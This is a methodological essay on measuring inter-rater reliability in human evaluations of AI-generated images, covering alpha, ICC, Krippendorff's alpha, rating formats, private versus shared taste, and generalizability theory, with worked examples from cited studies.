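People use these names loosely, as in *Supporting creative agency* (Zhu, 2026). In Zhu's experiment, 80 art students in China each made a picture with Nano Banana 2 from the keywords "balcony" and "cat". Half of them first received prompts that encouraged them to plan and revise. Three experts then scored each picture from 1 to 7 for content, style and composition. The methods section says that Zhu checked the experts' scores with "ICC(2,k) or Cronbach's alpha", as though either would do. ICC(2,k) is the absolute-agreement ICC of an average, so it falls when some experts are consistently stricter than others, while alpha does not.

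The choice between Cronbach's alpha and the ICC made little difference here. In Zhu's table, alpha was 0.691, 0.695 and 0.638 for the three criteria, and the ICC was 0.675, 0.692 and 0.635. By Liljequist and colleagues' test, the experts were about equally strict. If one expert had been much harsher than the others, only the ICC would have fallen.

Zhu calls the reliability moderate and warns that the largest effect, a gap of 1.30 standard deviations in visual style between the two groups of students, may overstate the true difference somewhat. The usual correction for unreliability would instead make the gap larger, because random error in the experts' scores spreads out the scores within each group and so shrinks the gap in standard deviations. Dividing 1.30 by the square root of the reliability, 0.692, gives about 1.56.

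### What a large panel can hide

If two raters' scores have a correlation of only 0.10, they barely agree. But by the Spearman–Brown formula, the average score from 80 such raters has a reliability of 8/8.9, or 0.90, which most researchers would call excellent. Each rater's errors are large, but they mostly cancel in the average, leaving the small part that the raters' scores have in common.

Kramer and colleagues object to this use of Cronbach's alpha in research on first impressions of faces, where it is the standard measure of agreement. Adding good questions to a test makes it more reliable, but recruiting more people doesn't make people agree more. The researchers conclude that a high value means only that the panel's average is a good estimate of the average in the wider population. The later paper *Perception of threat and intent to harm from vocal and facial cues* notes that a growing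 number of studies raise the same concern.

In *Affective Ratings of Pictures Related to Interpersonal Situations*, Blekić, Kandana Arachchige and colleagues (2021) had 196 students rate 79 photographs from 1 to 9 on how pleasant and how exciting they were. To measure reliability, they repeatedly split the students into two random halves and correlated the halves' average ratings. The correlation was 0.998 for pleasantness and 0.977 for excitement, which they call excellent and outstanding. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse, with 98 students in each half, gives a reliability of about 0.84 for one student's pleasantness ratings but only about 0.30 for one student's excitement ratings. Students disagreed most about how exciting they found a picture of Mickey and Minnie at Disneyland, for which the excitement ratings averaged 5.17 with a standard deviation of 2.72.

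Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) found something similar with generated images in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. They had 169 people rate faces made with Stable Diffusion on a scale from 0 (definitely human) to 100 (definitely AI), and they report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 across raters. Correlating the averages of two random halves of the raters gave 0.70, or 0.83 after the Spearman–Brown correction for the full panel. Each of the 320 faces received about 21 ratings, so the corrected figure implies a reliability of about 0.19 for a single rater.

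| | People behind each average | Reliability of the average | Implied reliability of one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blekić and colleagues, pleasantness | 98 | 0.998 | 0.84 |
| Ma, Yang and Chen, faithfulness to figures of speech | 12 | 0.978 | 0.78 |
| Blekić and colleagues, excitement | 98 | 0.977 | 0.30 |
| Mitrevska and colleagues, looking AI-generated | about 21 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Zhu, visual style | 3 | 0.695 | 0.43 |

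The last column is approximate because the coefficients are not all of exactly the same kind, but it still puts the studies in a different order. The average rating is almost equally reliable in the second and third rows, but a single rater is far more reliable in the second. Zhu's three experts have the lowest reliability for the average, yet each of them is a better guide to the panel's shared opinion than one of Mitrevska and colleagues' participants.

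This doesn't make the large-panel averages wrong. Mitrevska and colleagues needed faces that people in general see as artificial, and they kept only the 82 whose average was clearly above 60. The relevant measure for that purpose is the reliability of the average. But they also describe the result as "cross-rater agreement", which is better measured by their finding that 84% of people, on average, rated the selected faces above 70.

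Their Cronbach's alpha is also hard to interpret. Kramer and colleagues note that Cronbach's alpha is in effect the average of all possible split-half reliabilities, so 0.90 and 0.83 are further apart than expected. The likely reason is that each person rated only 40 of the 320 faces, while the usual formula requires everyone to rate every face. With seven eighths of the ratings missing, the result depends on how the researchers handled the missing ratings.

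### When different people rate different images

In few image studies does every rater rate every image, because few people are willing to rate thousands of them. In the extreme case, each image gets only one rating, so agreement can't be measured directly.

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images from 14 generators on seven attributes, such as style, anatomy and overall quality. Only one person rated each pair, so Parthasarathy and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha by grouping the ratings by generator instead of by image pair. Alpha was well above 0 for all seven attributes, which they interpreted as good agreement between raters.

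This calculation replaces the observed disagreement about one image pair with the spread of a generator's results over many prompts and raters. A generator that draws excellent landscapes and terrible hands would have a wide spread even if its raters agreed perfectly. If everyone answered at random, the generators would all get similar results and the coefficient would be close to 0. A positive value is therefore decent evidence that raters share some opinion of the generators, but its size is weak evidence of whether two people would agree on the same pair.

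Parthasarathy and colleagues have better evidence in the same paper. They had college students rate some of the pairs again, and the students' ratings correlated with the researchers' at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the attribute. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters and corrects for chance, ranged from 0.34 to 0.70. The paper's overall ranking of the generators also had a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from a much larger public rating site.

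In most studies, each image gets more than one rating, but not every rater rates every image. Otani and colleagues' 148 workers, for example, each did about 100 of the 15,000 rating tasks. This affects the choice between a consistency ICC and an agreement ICC. A strict rater doesn't affect the ranking when everyone rates every image, but when raters differ from image to image, one image may get three strict raters and another three lenient ones, which affects the ranking. The consistency ICC leaves out this error, so it is too high.

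Differences in raters' strictness affect the ranking of two images less when the images share more raters. If three of six students are chosen at random to rate each image, two images share 1.5 raters on average, and about half of the rater variance that the absolute-agreement formula counts still affects the ranking. A study's design can reduce this effect. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues' rating screen showed all nine generators' images for a prompt together, so a strict student would presumably have marked down all nine, leaving their order for that prompt unchanged.

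Earlier guides covered only designs where everyone rates everything or where each image has its own separate raters. Ten Hove and colleagues wrote their updated guidelines largely to fill this gap, and they warn against treating a partly filled table as if it came from one of those two simpler designs. Their 2025 follow-up, *How to estimate intraclass correlation coefficients for interrater reliability*, compares three ways of estimating the ICC from planned incomplete data. They prefer a random-effects model fitted by maximum likelihood, with confidence intervals from simulation, and they supply the R code.

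## Two answers to low agreement between raters

Even careful raters often disagree about generated images. In Otani and colleagues' study, experienced workers rating fidelity reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.53, below the conventional minimum for even tentative conclusions. Some researchers blame the usual question, which asks for a single number from 1 to 5 on something as broad as realism, and expect people to agree once they have something definite to judge. Others treat much of the disagreement as a finding, because people differ in which pictures they like and which offend them. On this view, a researcher who changes the question until everyone agrees may no longer be measuring what people think.

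### Giving raters something definite to judge

Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, make the most detailed case against the broad question. They argue that researchers should rate a generator's skills in different ways because the skills differ in kind. Whether a plate holds three apples is a yes-or-no question, while distortions appear in particular places in an image and spelling mistakes in particular words. With a single score, every rater has to decide how many points to deduct for a melted hand or a missing letter.

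To test this, they recruited six professional annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning. For each skill, they generated images from 30 prompts with three open generators (FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-dev and Z-Image-Turbo), for up to 90 images per skill. The same six people used every rating format, so differences between formats can't come from having different raters.

The annotators first rated each image from 1 to 5 for realism and absence of artifacts such as fused fingers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39, and the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart on 62% of the images. The annotators then painted over the defective regions with a brush tool, and each image's score was the share of its pixels that they had marked. Alpha rose to 0.82.

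For text inside images, the annotators tried three formats. When they only marked the text as right or wrong, alpha was 0.63. This format gives one wrong letter the same mark as complete gibberish, so a rater who overlooks or forgives the letter gives the opposite mark from one who doesn't. Alpha was 0.81 on a 1-to-5 scale. In the third format, they marked each expected word as right or wrong, and also marked any gap between words where extra text appeared. The score is the number of correct words minus the number of marked gaps, divided by the number of expected words, with a minimum of 0. If a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" and comes out as "OPEN 24 24 HOUR", two words are right and one gap is marked, so the score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Alpha for these scores was 0.89.

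Another problem is that annotators may not know what a particular landmark, artistic style, or named character or product looks like. When they were asked whether an image showed one of these and could answer "unsure", they did so 63% of the time. With three reference pictures to look at, they did so only 2.5% of the time. Agreement rose less, and it was highest when they graded the similarity instead of answering yes or no.

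| | Format | Krippendorff's alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.27–0.50 |
| | Marked regions | 0.82 | 0.56–0.89 |
| Text in the image | Yes/no | 0.63 | 0.47–0.75 |
| | 1 to 5 | 0.81 | 0.71–0.86 |
| | Word by word | 0.89 | 0.79–0.94 |
| Landmarks, styles, names | Yes/no | 0.47 | 0.25–0.68 |
| | Yes/no with references | 0.57 | 0.47–0.66 |
| | Graded with references | 0.64 | 0.54–0.72 |

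The 1-to-5 scale did badly on artifacts and quite well on text, which suggests that the five points are not its main fault. Raters can use them consistently when they know what they are scoring. The gain from 0.81 to 0.89 is less certain than the gain for artifacts because the intervals overlap. However, overlap is a crude test when the same people rate the same images.

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and much larger study, had similar results. It collected about 108,000 ratings, in four formats, of images from four generators that are now old. Half of its 2,000 prompts tested particular skills, such as counting or drawing shapes. On these prompts, alpha ranged across generators from 0.56 to 0.59 for a 1-to-5 scale, from 0.67 to 0.72 when raters judged the prompt word by word, and from 0.70 to 0.75 when they answered a list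 of yes/no questions about it. The other half came from existing collections, and on these the two more detailed formats did not consistently have higher alpha. For the generator SDXL, alpha was 0.76 for the 1-to-5 scale and only 0.57 for the yes/no questions.

### What a marked area doesn't measure

The comparison of formats for rating artifacts changed the question as well as the format. The 1-to-5 question covered realism as well as artifacts and asked how bad the image was overall, while the brush only had annotators mark where the defects were. Two people can agree about every defect in an image and still disagree about whether the defects ruin it, and the marked area doesn't capture that disagreement.

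Marked area is also a poor measure of severity. A sixth finger on a small figure might cover 0.1% of an image, and a faint smear across the sky 10%. By area the smear is a hundred times worse, but most viewers would probably notice the finger first. Eldesokey and colleagues acknowledge that the brush also doesn't fully capture missing objects or parts of objects. If a hand has no thumb, for example, the rater has nothing to paint over.

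Some of the improvement in the figures may come from how disagreement was calculated. The researchers counted an "extreme disagreement" when two raters differed by at least 40% of the scoring range, and they found none with the brush. On a five-point scale, that threshold is a gap of two points. With the brush, one rater would have to mark at least 40 percentage points more of the image than another. When the researchers later tested four generators, including two of the same three, the artifact scores ran from 0.995 to 0.998 out of 1. These scores imply that annotators marked well under 1% of a typical image, which made a 40-point disagreement almost impossible.

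Krippendorff's alpha can be misleading for a similar reason. Suppose two raters mark ten images. On nine of them, one rater marks 1% and the other marks nothing, roughly taking turns. On the tenth, which is badly damaged, they mark 30% and 28%. The average squared difference between marks on the same image is 1.3, the average squared difference between any two of the 20 marks is about 155, and alpha is 1 − 1.3/155 = 0.99. Alpha is this high because of the tenth image, even though the raters disagreed on the other nine about whether there was anything to mark. The real interval for the brush is wide, from 0.56 to 0.89, as one would expect if much of the agreement came from a few badly damaged images.

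Eldesokey and colleagues suggest, based on the near-perfect scores, that recent generators have largely closed the gap in suppressing artifacts. That may be true, but Z-Image-Turbo's 0.995 and Nano-Banana's 0.998 also mean that annotators marked two and a half times as much of Z-Image-Turbo's images. The brush is most useful for showing a developer where the defects are, but is less convincing as a measure of how much they matter.

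### A checklist with severities

One could address low agreement by having raters name and grade each defect. Muhr, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Generated Photorealistic Images of Human Anatomy*, built such a checklist for pictures of people. It combines five body regions (face, torso, hands, limbs and feet) with five kinds of error (missing parts, extra parts, and wrong proportion, orientation or configuration), making 25 boxes. Annotators also grade each error as slight, medium or severe, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The error score divides the number of faulty parts by the number that should be visible, so one severely deformed hand in a picture with four hands adds 0.25 to the image's score.

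The questions are very specific, and Muhr and colleagues wrote a manual with worked examples. Four annotators used it to rate 240 images from DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade, and two of them rated each image in a random quarter of the set. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 for the total error score and 0.45 for the boxes they ticked. The researchers call this agreement relatively poor.

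One likely reason is that annotators have to classify an error as well as see it. The manual counts a hand that has merged with a fork as an error of configuration. If one annotator ticks that box and another ticks proportion for the same hand, they disagree on two boxes, although both think the hand is wrong. Differences in strictness probably lower agreement too. Alpha rose to 0.57 when Muhr and colleagues sorted the images into low, medium and high severity according to each annotator's own range of scores, which cancels out much of the difference.

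The checklist still separated the generators clearly. DALL·E 3 had an average error score of 0.82, and the other two had about 2. Raters can agree poorly on single images and still distinguish the generators when the difference is this large. But the poor agreement weakens the claim that raters will agree once researchers ask for specifics.

### Comparing two images at a time

Another option is to drop scores and ask which of two images is better. A strict rater and a lenient one can then give the same answer without agreeing on what a score of 3 means. This method has drawbacks, as Eldesokey and colleagues point out. A preference depends on the other image, so the preferred image may still be bad, and the choice doesn't show which feature of the image decided it. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of generators. For the nine generators in *TextCanvasBench*, raters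 would have had to compare 36 pairs for every prompt instead of scoring nine images.

Side-by-side comparison didn't improve agreement in the Gecko study either. With the same number of raters, alpha for side-by-side choices was below 0.5 in 6 of the 12 comparisons between generators. Wiles and colleagues also used the ratings from each of the other three formats to predict which image people would prefer side by side, and were right only about 70% of the time. This isn't surprising if both images match the prompt, because raters then have to choose on some other basis and may not all use the same one.

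### Leaving out the prompts that divide people

Wiles and colleagues also found that the ranking of generators depended on the format. On the prompts from existing collections, Imagen had the lowest average on the 1-to-5 scale, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the lowest on the yes/no questions. They traced some of the conflicts to prompts that are hard to judge in any format, such as "a futuristic sculpture" and "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf", which only makes sense to people who know the Scottish soft drink.

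They therefore made a list of "reliable prompts", keeping only those on which raters' disagreement was below half of the maximum for every generator and every format except side-by-side choice. This left 531 of the 1,000 prompts from existing collections and 725 of the 1,000 skill prompts. On the remaining skill prompts, all the formats now ranked the generators in the same order. Agreement on side-by-side choices, which were not used to select the prompts, rose only a little, from 0.45 to 0.47 on one set and from 0.49 to 0.54 on the other.

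This is a reasonable way to find prompts on which a ranking is stable, but it also changes what the study measures. For example, a generator that is very good at futuristic sculptures gets no credit for it. Wiles and colleagues warn that the remaining prompts may be easier and that some of the removed ones may have been meaningful.

The two example prompts are also hard for different reasons. A reference photograph would show whether the bottle is Irn-Bru, just as references helped Eldesokey and colleagues' annotators to recognise landmarks. But people who disagree about what counts as futuristic may all be judging competently, and no photograph can settle their disagreement. Other researchers think a study should report this kind of disagreement.

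### Shared and private taste

Psychologists have long studied this problem in ratings of beauty. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, divides people's judgements of faces into shared taste, the standards that make two people agree to some extent, and private taste, the standards of one person that produce *replicable* disagreement with everyone else.

Rating the same image twice shows whether a rater's disagreement with the panel is replicable. Suppose a panel gives a glossy portrait an average of 3, and Ana gives it a 5. She may love glossy portraits, or she may have misread the scale or clicked the wrong button. A single rating can't distinguish these cases. If she gives it a 5 again a week later, without seeing her first answer, private taste becomes the better explanation, and if she gives it a 3, the first answer was probably noise. Intraclass correlations for fixed raters need repeat ratings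 for the same reason.

Low agreement between raters can come from noise in each person's ratings rather than from private taste. Hönekopp imagines raters whose ratings correlate at 0.40 with one another's and also at 0.40 with their own a week later. They agree with one another as well as they agree with themselves, so everything stable in their ratings is shared, and the rest is noise.

Two correlations give a quick estimate of how much of the stable variance in ratings comes from private taste. Let S be the variance from shared taste, P the variance from private taste and N the noise. Differences in overall strictness are left out because they don't affect correlations. Two people's ratings correlate at about S/(S + P + N), and one person's two ratings at about (S + P)/(S + P + N). Dividing the first correlation by the second gives S/(S + P), the shared part of the stable variance. Hönekopp's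 beholder index is the private part, P/(S + P), calculated from the variances themselves.

### How much of taste is private

In Hönekopp's first experiment, 31 people rated 77 photographs of faces from 1 to 7, then rated them again a week later. The beholder index was 0.49, so private and shared taste were about equally strong. The index was 0.56 in an experiment with Asian, Black and white raters and faces, and 0.44 in one with 100 students.

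*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used the same design, with 95 women rating 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces twice, a week apart. Among the women who rated by their own taste, the private share was 74% for the paintings and 36% for the faces. Cronbach's alpha across raters was still 0.92 for the paintings because the panel was large.

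Besides the attractiveness studies, Kramer and colleagues had people rate faces twice on other traits. The quick estimate can be applied to all three studies:

| What people rated | Two different raters | Same rater twice | Private share, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face (Kramer and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.87 | 9% |
| Attractiveness of a face (Leder and colleagues) | 0.48–0.58 | 0.80 | 28–40% |
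| Dominance of a face (Kramer and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.62 | 40% |
| Attractiveness of a face (Hönekopp, first experiment) | 0.40 | 0.74 | 46% |
| Liking for an abstract painting (Leder and colleagues) | about 0.20 | 0.71 | 72% |

People were nearly as consistent with themselves about paintings as about faces, so noise doesn't explain why they agreed so much less about paintings.

The subject of the picture has a similar effect in Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, where people agreed far more about faces and landscapes than about buildings and artworks. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and the outsides of buildings. They agreed more about the landscapes but were equally consistent with themselves on both. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in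 empirical aesthetics*, puts the agreement at 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for visual art. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, in *Beautiful nature* (2018), reports that faces and landscapes also produced the most agreement in a task without rating scales, in which people pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourite images on the screen.

All of these studies used photographs or human art, but image generators produce the same kinds of picture. If the pattern carries over, raters will agree more about aesthetic quality on a benchmark of mostly portraits than on one of mostly posters and abstract designs, even when the raters and the question are the same.

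The private share also depends on how similar the pictures are. Hönekopp divided each set of faces into the half with middling average ratings and the half with the highest and lowest. The private variance was almost the same in both halves (0.64 and 0.68), but the shared variance was 0.13 in the middling half and 1.26 in the other. The beholder index was therefore 0.84 for the middling faces and 0.35 for the rest. The private share probably also rises as image generators improve, because fewer images have obvious failures that everyone marks down, so more of the remaining variation in ratings comes from differences in taste.

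It is less clear whether a rater's overall strictness counts as taste. Someone who gives low marks to every face may just avoid the top of the scale, or may like all the faces less. Hönekopp found some evidence that strict raters like the faces less in his third experiment, where people who gave higher ratings on average also tended to look at the faces for longer (correlations between 0.23 and 0.31). Counting strictness as taste raises the private share in his first experiment from 49% to 57%.

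### When groups of raters differ

Raters can disagree because of their backgrounds as well as their personal tastes. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups of nearly equal size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. They rated the harmfulness of 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated images on a five-point scale, and 20 to 30 or more people rated each pair. Overall agreement was only 0.24.

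The groups differed only slightly. A randomly chosen woman's rating was higher than a randomly chosen man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black and white raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest raters. Most of the disagreement must therefore be among people in the same group.

Small average differences can still change decisions about particular images. The researchers simulated the common practice of averaging five ratings and calling an image unsafe if the average exceeds a threshold. When all five raters were Black, all Latinx or all South Asian, the panel flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that a panel of everyone else rated safe. That is about 6% of the 450 pairs chosen to test for bias, and a researcher who reported only the overall average would miss these differences.

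Rastogi and colleagues deliberately picked pairs on which earlier judges had been split, so the low agreement they found isn't an estimate for ordinary generated images. They also describe no repeat ratings, so we can't tell from their data how much of the disagreement within groups is stable opinion and how much is noise. The differences between groups are more reliable, because careless clicking would shrink them rather than create them.

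Rewording the question also reduced the differences between raters. Raters said how harmful they found each image themselves and how harmful others would find it. The probability for women and men fell from 0.55 on the first question to 0.52 on the second, and for Black and white raters from 0.57 to 0.53. Leder and colleagues found a similar reduction when they told half of their participants to rate by other people's taste. The private share fell from 36% to 27% for faces and from 74% to 68% for paintings.

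Asking raters what other people would like can increase agreement, but their answers aren't interchangeable with ratings of what they like themselves. In Leder and colleagues' study, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for abstract paintings. People know roughly which faces others find attractive, but they are much worse at guessing which abstract paintings others like.

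### Spelling and liking

The case for reporting disagreement also has a weakness, because repeat ratings separate stable answers from unstable ones but don't show whether a stable answer is correct. Someone who has never seen an Irn-Bru bottle will probably give the same wrong answer next week, and by Hönekopp's method this would count as private taste. A researcher needs to rule out ignorance and misunderstanding, for example with reference pictures and clearer wording, before calling the remaining disagreement taste.

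Both answers can therefore be right, but for different questions. Spelling, the number of apples and the presence of a landmark have correct answers, so a rater who differs from them has made an error. Improving the rating format is worth the effort for such questions, as the results for word-by-word marking suggest. Successful ratings would resemble Kramer and colleagues' result for gender, where raters agreed with one another (0.79) almost as well as with themselves (0.87). *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports a similar divide. Shared judgement outweighed individual judgement for directly observable features such as masculinity, and the reverse was true for trustworthiness, which people have to infer.

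In that study, yes/no answers also raised the shared part compared with scales of several points. Eldesokey and colleagues found the reverse for text in images, where the 1-to-5 scale did better than yes/no. This may be because text can be partly right, as when a sign has one wrong letter, and a yes/no question forces raters to call it either right or wrong. So it's unsafe to assume that fewer answer options always produce better agreement.

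Liking is different because it has no correct answer. Eldesokey and colleagues kept the plain 1-to-5 scale for overall aesthetic quality, though they replaced it almost everywhere else. Realism and the severity of defects fall in between, and it may help to split each rating into two questions. Raters can mark where the defects are and then rate how much they spoil the picture. If they agree on the location but not the severity, the researcher knows that they saw the same defects but differed in how much they minded them.

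When raters judge how much they like images, the average alone leaves out too much. Suppose 100 people rate the images of two generators, and generator A's average is 0.2 points higher than B's. Everyone might like A's images slightly more, or 60 people might rate them a whole point higher and 40 a whole point lower (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). Hönekopp recommends that researchers who link a facial feature to attractiveness report how many judges the link holds for. The same advice works for generators, and it requires no extra ratings if each person has rated images from both.

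## Whether the score describes the image, the rater or the generator

A reliability coefficient measures how well scores distinguish between things, so a researcher has to specify whether those things are images, raters or generators before interpreting it. People who test questionnaires and people who check agreement between raters often misunderstand each other on this point. A study can have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93 across its items even if another rater would give the same images different scores. Neither alpha nor rater agreement shows whether the generators would rank the same on new prompts.

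### What goes in the rows

If each rater is a row in Ana, Ben and Chloe's earlier ratings of one image on four items, the item variances are 1, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 3. The raters' totals are 18, 15 and 12, with a variance of 9. Cronbach's alpha is therefore 4/3 × (1 − 3/9) = 0.89.

The value is high because Ana gave higher marks than Chloe on almost everything. It can't reflect how well the questions separate good images from bad ones, because there is only one image. In this layout, disagreement between raters raises the coefficient, and if all three had given identical answers, there would have been no variance between them to analyse.

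With many images, the answer depends on where the variance in the ratings comes from. Suppose many raters score many images on the same four items, and the variance divides as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Variance component | Size | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.50 | Some images get higher marks from people in general |
| Rater | 0.20 | Some people give higher marks to everything |
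| Item | 0.05 | Some questions get higher marks than others |
| Image × rater | 0.40 | Ana likes this particular image more than others do |
| Image × item | 0.10 | This image is sharp but its colours are dull |
| Rater × item | 0.05 | Ben is strict about distortions in every image |
| Residual | 0.20 | Everything else, including slips |

Image × rater variance makes up 44% of the combined image and image × rater variance, close to the share of private taste that Hönekopp found in ratings of faces.

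Cronbach's alpha counts as signal whatever makes one row higher than another on all the items. It counts as error whatever makes the items move differently from row to row, and averaging four items divides that error by four. The item component drops out, since a question that everyone marks low shifts a whole column. What counts as signal therefore depends on the rows:

| One row is | Signal | Error | Cronbach's alpha |
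|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, for a single image | rater + image × rater = 0.60 | (rater × item + residual)/4 = 0.0625 | 0.91 |
| One rater's view of one image, with all images pooled | image + rater + image × rater = 1.10 | (image × item + rater × item + residual)/4 = 0.0875 | 0.93 |
| One image, averaged over five raters | image + image × rater/5 = 0.58 | (image × item + residual/5)/4 = 0.035 | 0.94 |
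| One rater, averaged over 20 images | rater + image × rater/20 = 0.22 | (rater × item + residual/20)/4 = 0.015 | 0.94 |

The four values are nearly the same, but they measure different things. Less than half of the signal in the pooled value comes from differences between images, and that value would still be 0.91 if the images didn't differ at all. It therefore matters that Aziz and colleagues didn't make clear what a case was in their analysis. Luo and colleagues averaged each rater's scores over 20 images, which measures how well the questionnaire separates people.

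Li, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Artistic-Value Descriptions Are Associated with Higher Aesthetic Ratings than Social-Value Descriptions*, used another layout, with raters as rows and images as the "items". They had 61 people rate the beauty of 40 AI-generated variants of classical paintings, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.978 and 0.986 in the three groups. The same calculation on the invented components, with one question and 40 images, gives 0.94. In this layout, alpha measures whether people who rate one image generously also rate the others generously. Nine of the 61 people finished all 40 ratings in under a minute, and anyone who gives every image the same rating helps to raise alpha. Li and colleagues warn that their values don't show that the images measure a single attribute.

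One option, called multilevel reliability, is to calculate separate coefficients for differences between images and differences between raters of the same image. In the example, the coefficient between images is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.10/4) = 0.95, and the coefficient within images is the 0.91 from the single-image layout. The pooled 0.93 is a blend of the two. Separating them is an improvement, but the 0.95 applies to averages from an unlimited number of raters, which a researcher with five raters doesn't have.

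### Generalizability theory

Researchers in educational testing met the same problem decades ago. An essay mark depends on the student, the examiner and the essay question, and a single error term combines the effects of examiner and question. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues addressed this with generalizability theory, in a book published in 1972. In a standard example from *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), by the American National Council on Measurement in Education, two raters mark the answers of 100 people to four writing prompts. For image ratings, the image replaces the student and the items replace the writing prompts.

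The method has two steps, traditionally called the generalizability study and the decision study. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Beyond classical metrics* as two phases of analysis. The researcher first estimates the variance components, then uses them to predict the reliability of designs with other numbers of raters and items.

If the aim is to put images in order, the reliability of an image's score is

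relative reliability = image / (image + image × rater/R + image × item/K + residual/(R·K))

where R is the number of raters, K is the number of items, and every rater answers every item for every image. The rater component is missing because a strict rater lowers all the images equally. With one rater and four items, this gives

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.10/4 + 0.20/4) = 0.50/0.975 = 0.51

Although these ratings have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93, about half of the variance in an image's score is error if only one person rates it. With five raters, the reliability is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.08 + 0.025 + 0.01) = 0.81.

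Adding questions hardly helps. One rater answering 20 questions gives 0.50/(0.50 + 0.40 + 0.005 + 0.01) = 0.55, because the 0.40 for the rater's reaction to that particular image stays the same however many questions they answer. Unlimited questions would raise this only to 0.50/0.90 = 0.56, which two raters answering one question each also reach.

If the score has to mean something by itself, the strictness of the raters and the items matters too. A rule such as "publish every image with a 4 or more" is the usual case. The formula then has three more error terms:

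absolute reliability = image / (image + relative error + rater/R + item/K + rater × item/(R·K))

For five raters and four items, the relative error is 0.115 and the extra terms add 0.04 + 0.0125 + 0.0025, so the result is 0.50/0.67 = 0.75. The next table shows the results of both formulas for several designs.

| Raters | Items | Answers per image | Relative reliability | Absolute reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
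| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The designs with 20 answers per image all require the same number of clicks. The design with ten raters and two items performs slightly better than the others, but recruiting ten people usually costs more than recruiting five, and two items cover less of the construct than four.

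A score averaged over raters gets more reliable as their number grows, but some image researchers believe the opposite. *ImagenHub* (2023), a standard evaluation protocol for image generators, had ten people rate 15 Midjourney images. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.70 with three raters and 0.64 with ten, and the team settled on three. *Visual Persona* (2025) cited this analysis as a reason to have only four people rate each image, on the ground that more raters make the score less reliable. But Krippendorff's alpha describes how well single raters agree, not how reliable their average is. By the Spearman–Brown rule, the average of three raters at 0.70 has a reliability of about 0.88, and the average of ten at 0.64 has about 0.95. The drop from 0.70 to 0.64 on 15 images could also easily be chance.

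### What real ratings look like

Nobody seems to have published a full generalizability study of generated-image ratings as of December 2026, so for now the method has to be borrowed from educational testing. The closest match in design is a surgical study, *Development of a reliable surgical quality assurance tool for gastrectomy* (Harris, Butterworth and colleagues, 2024). Three surgeons judged photographs from 62 stomach operations on 20 items, mostly about whether the operating surgeon had cleared the tissue around particular arteries and veins. Cronbach's alpha was 0.869, but the reliability of one surgeon's score was 0.339. The overall coefficient for three surgeons, with both surgeons and items as sources of error, was 0.557, and reaching 0.8 would have required 13 surgeons.

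One of the three surgeons was an outlier. The other two alone reached 0.599, more than all three together, and a researcher looking only at Cronbach's alpha would have missed this. Harris and colleagues still conclude that the tool is reliable, but the 0.869 supports that conclusion much better than the 0.557 does.

*Where does the bias begin?* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has the best available figures for generated images. In its first experiment, 65 people used a 1-to-7 scale to rate how much they liked 40 paintings, all made with Gemini 3 Pro Image. The variance was 0.414 for raters, 0.131 for images and 1.016 for the residual. The relative reliability is therefore 0.131/(0.131 + 1.016) = 0.11 for one person's rating and 0.39 for the average of five people's ratings.

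Those figures are a little too low, because the researchers removed the difference between figurative and abstract paintings before estimating the image variance. People liked the figurative paintings 0.835 points more, and putting that difference back adds about 0.17 to the image variance, which raises the reliability to about 0.23 for one person and 0.60 for five. The researchers also kept only paintings that people couldn't reliably identify as AI-generated, and all of them came from one generator, so the images probably differed less than those in a typical benchmark.

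The split is also incomplete. Each person answered one question about each painting, once, so the residual of 1.016 mixes private taste with noise. Repeat ratings would separate the two, as in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, where the statistical model has separate terms for the image, the person, the combination of the two, and the viewing. Several items per image partly separate them too, which is why the invented example can have an image × rater component. But if Ana misreads the prompt, all four of her answers about that image are affected, and that component includes her mistake along with her taste.

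### Fixed and random factors

Items and prompts, like raters, can be treated as fixed or random. Treating a factor as fixed moves its interaction with the image from the error into the signal.

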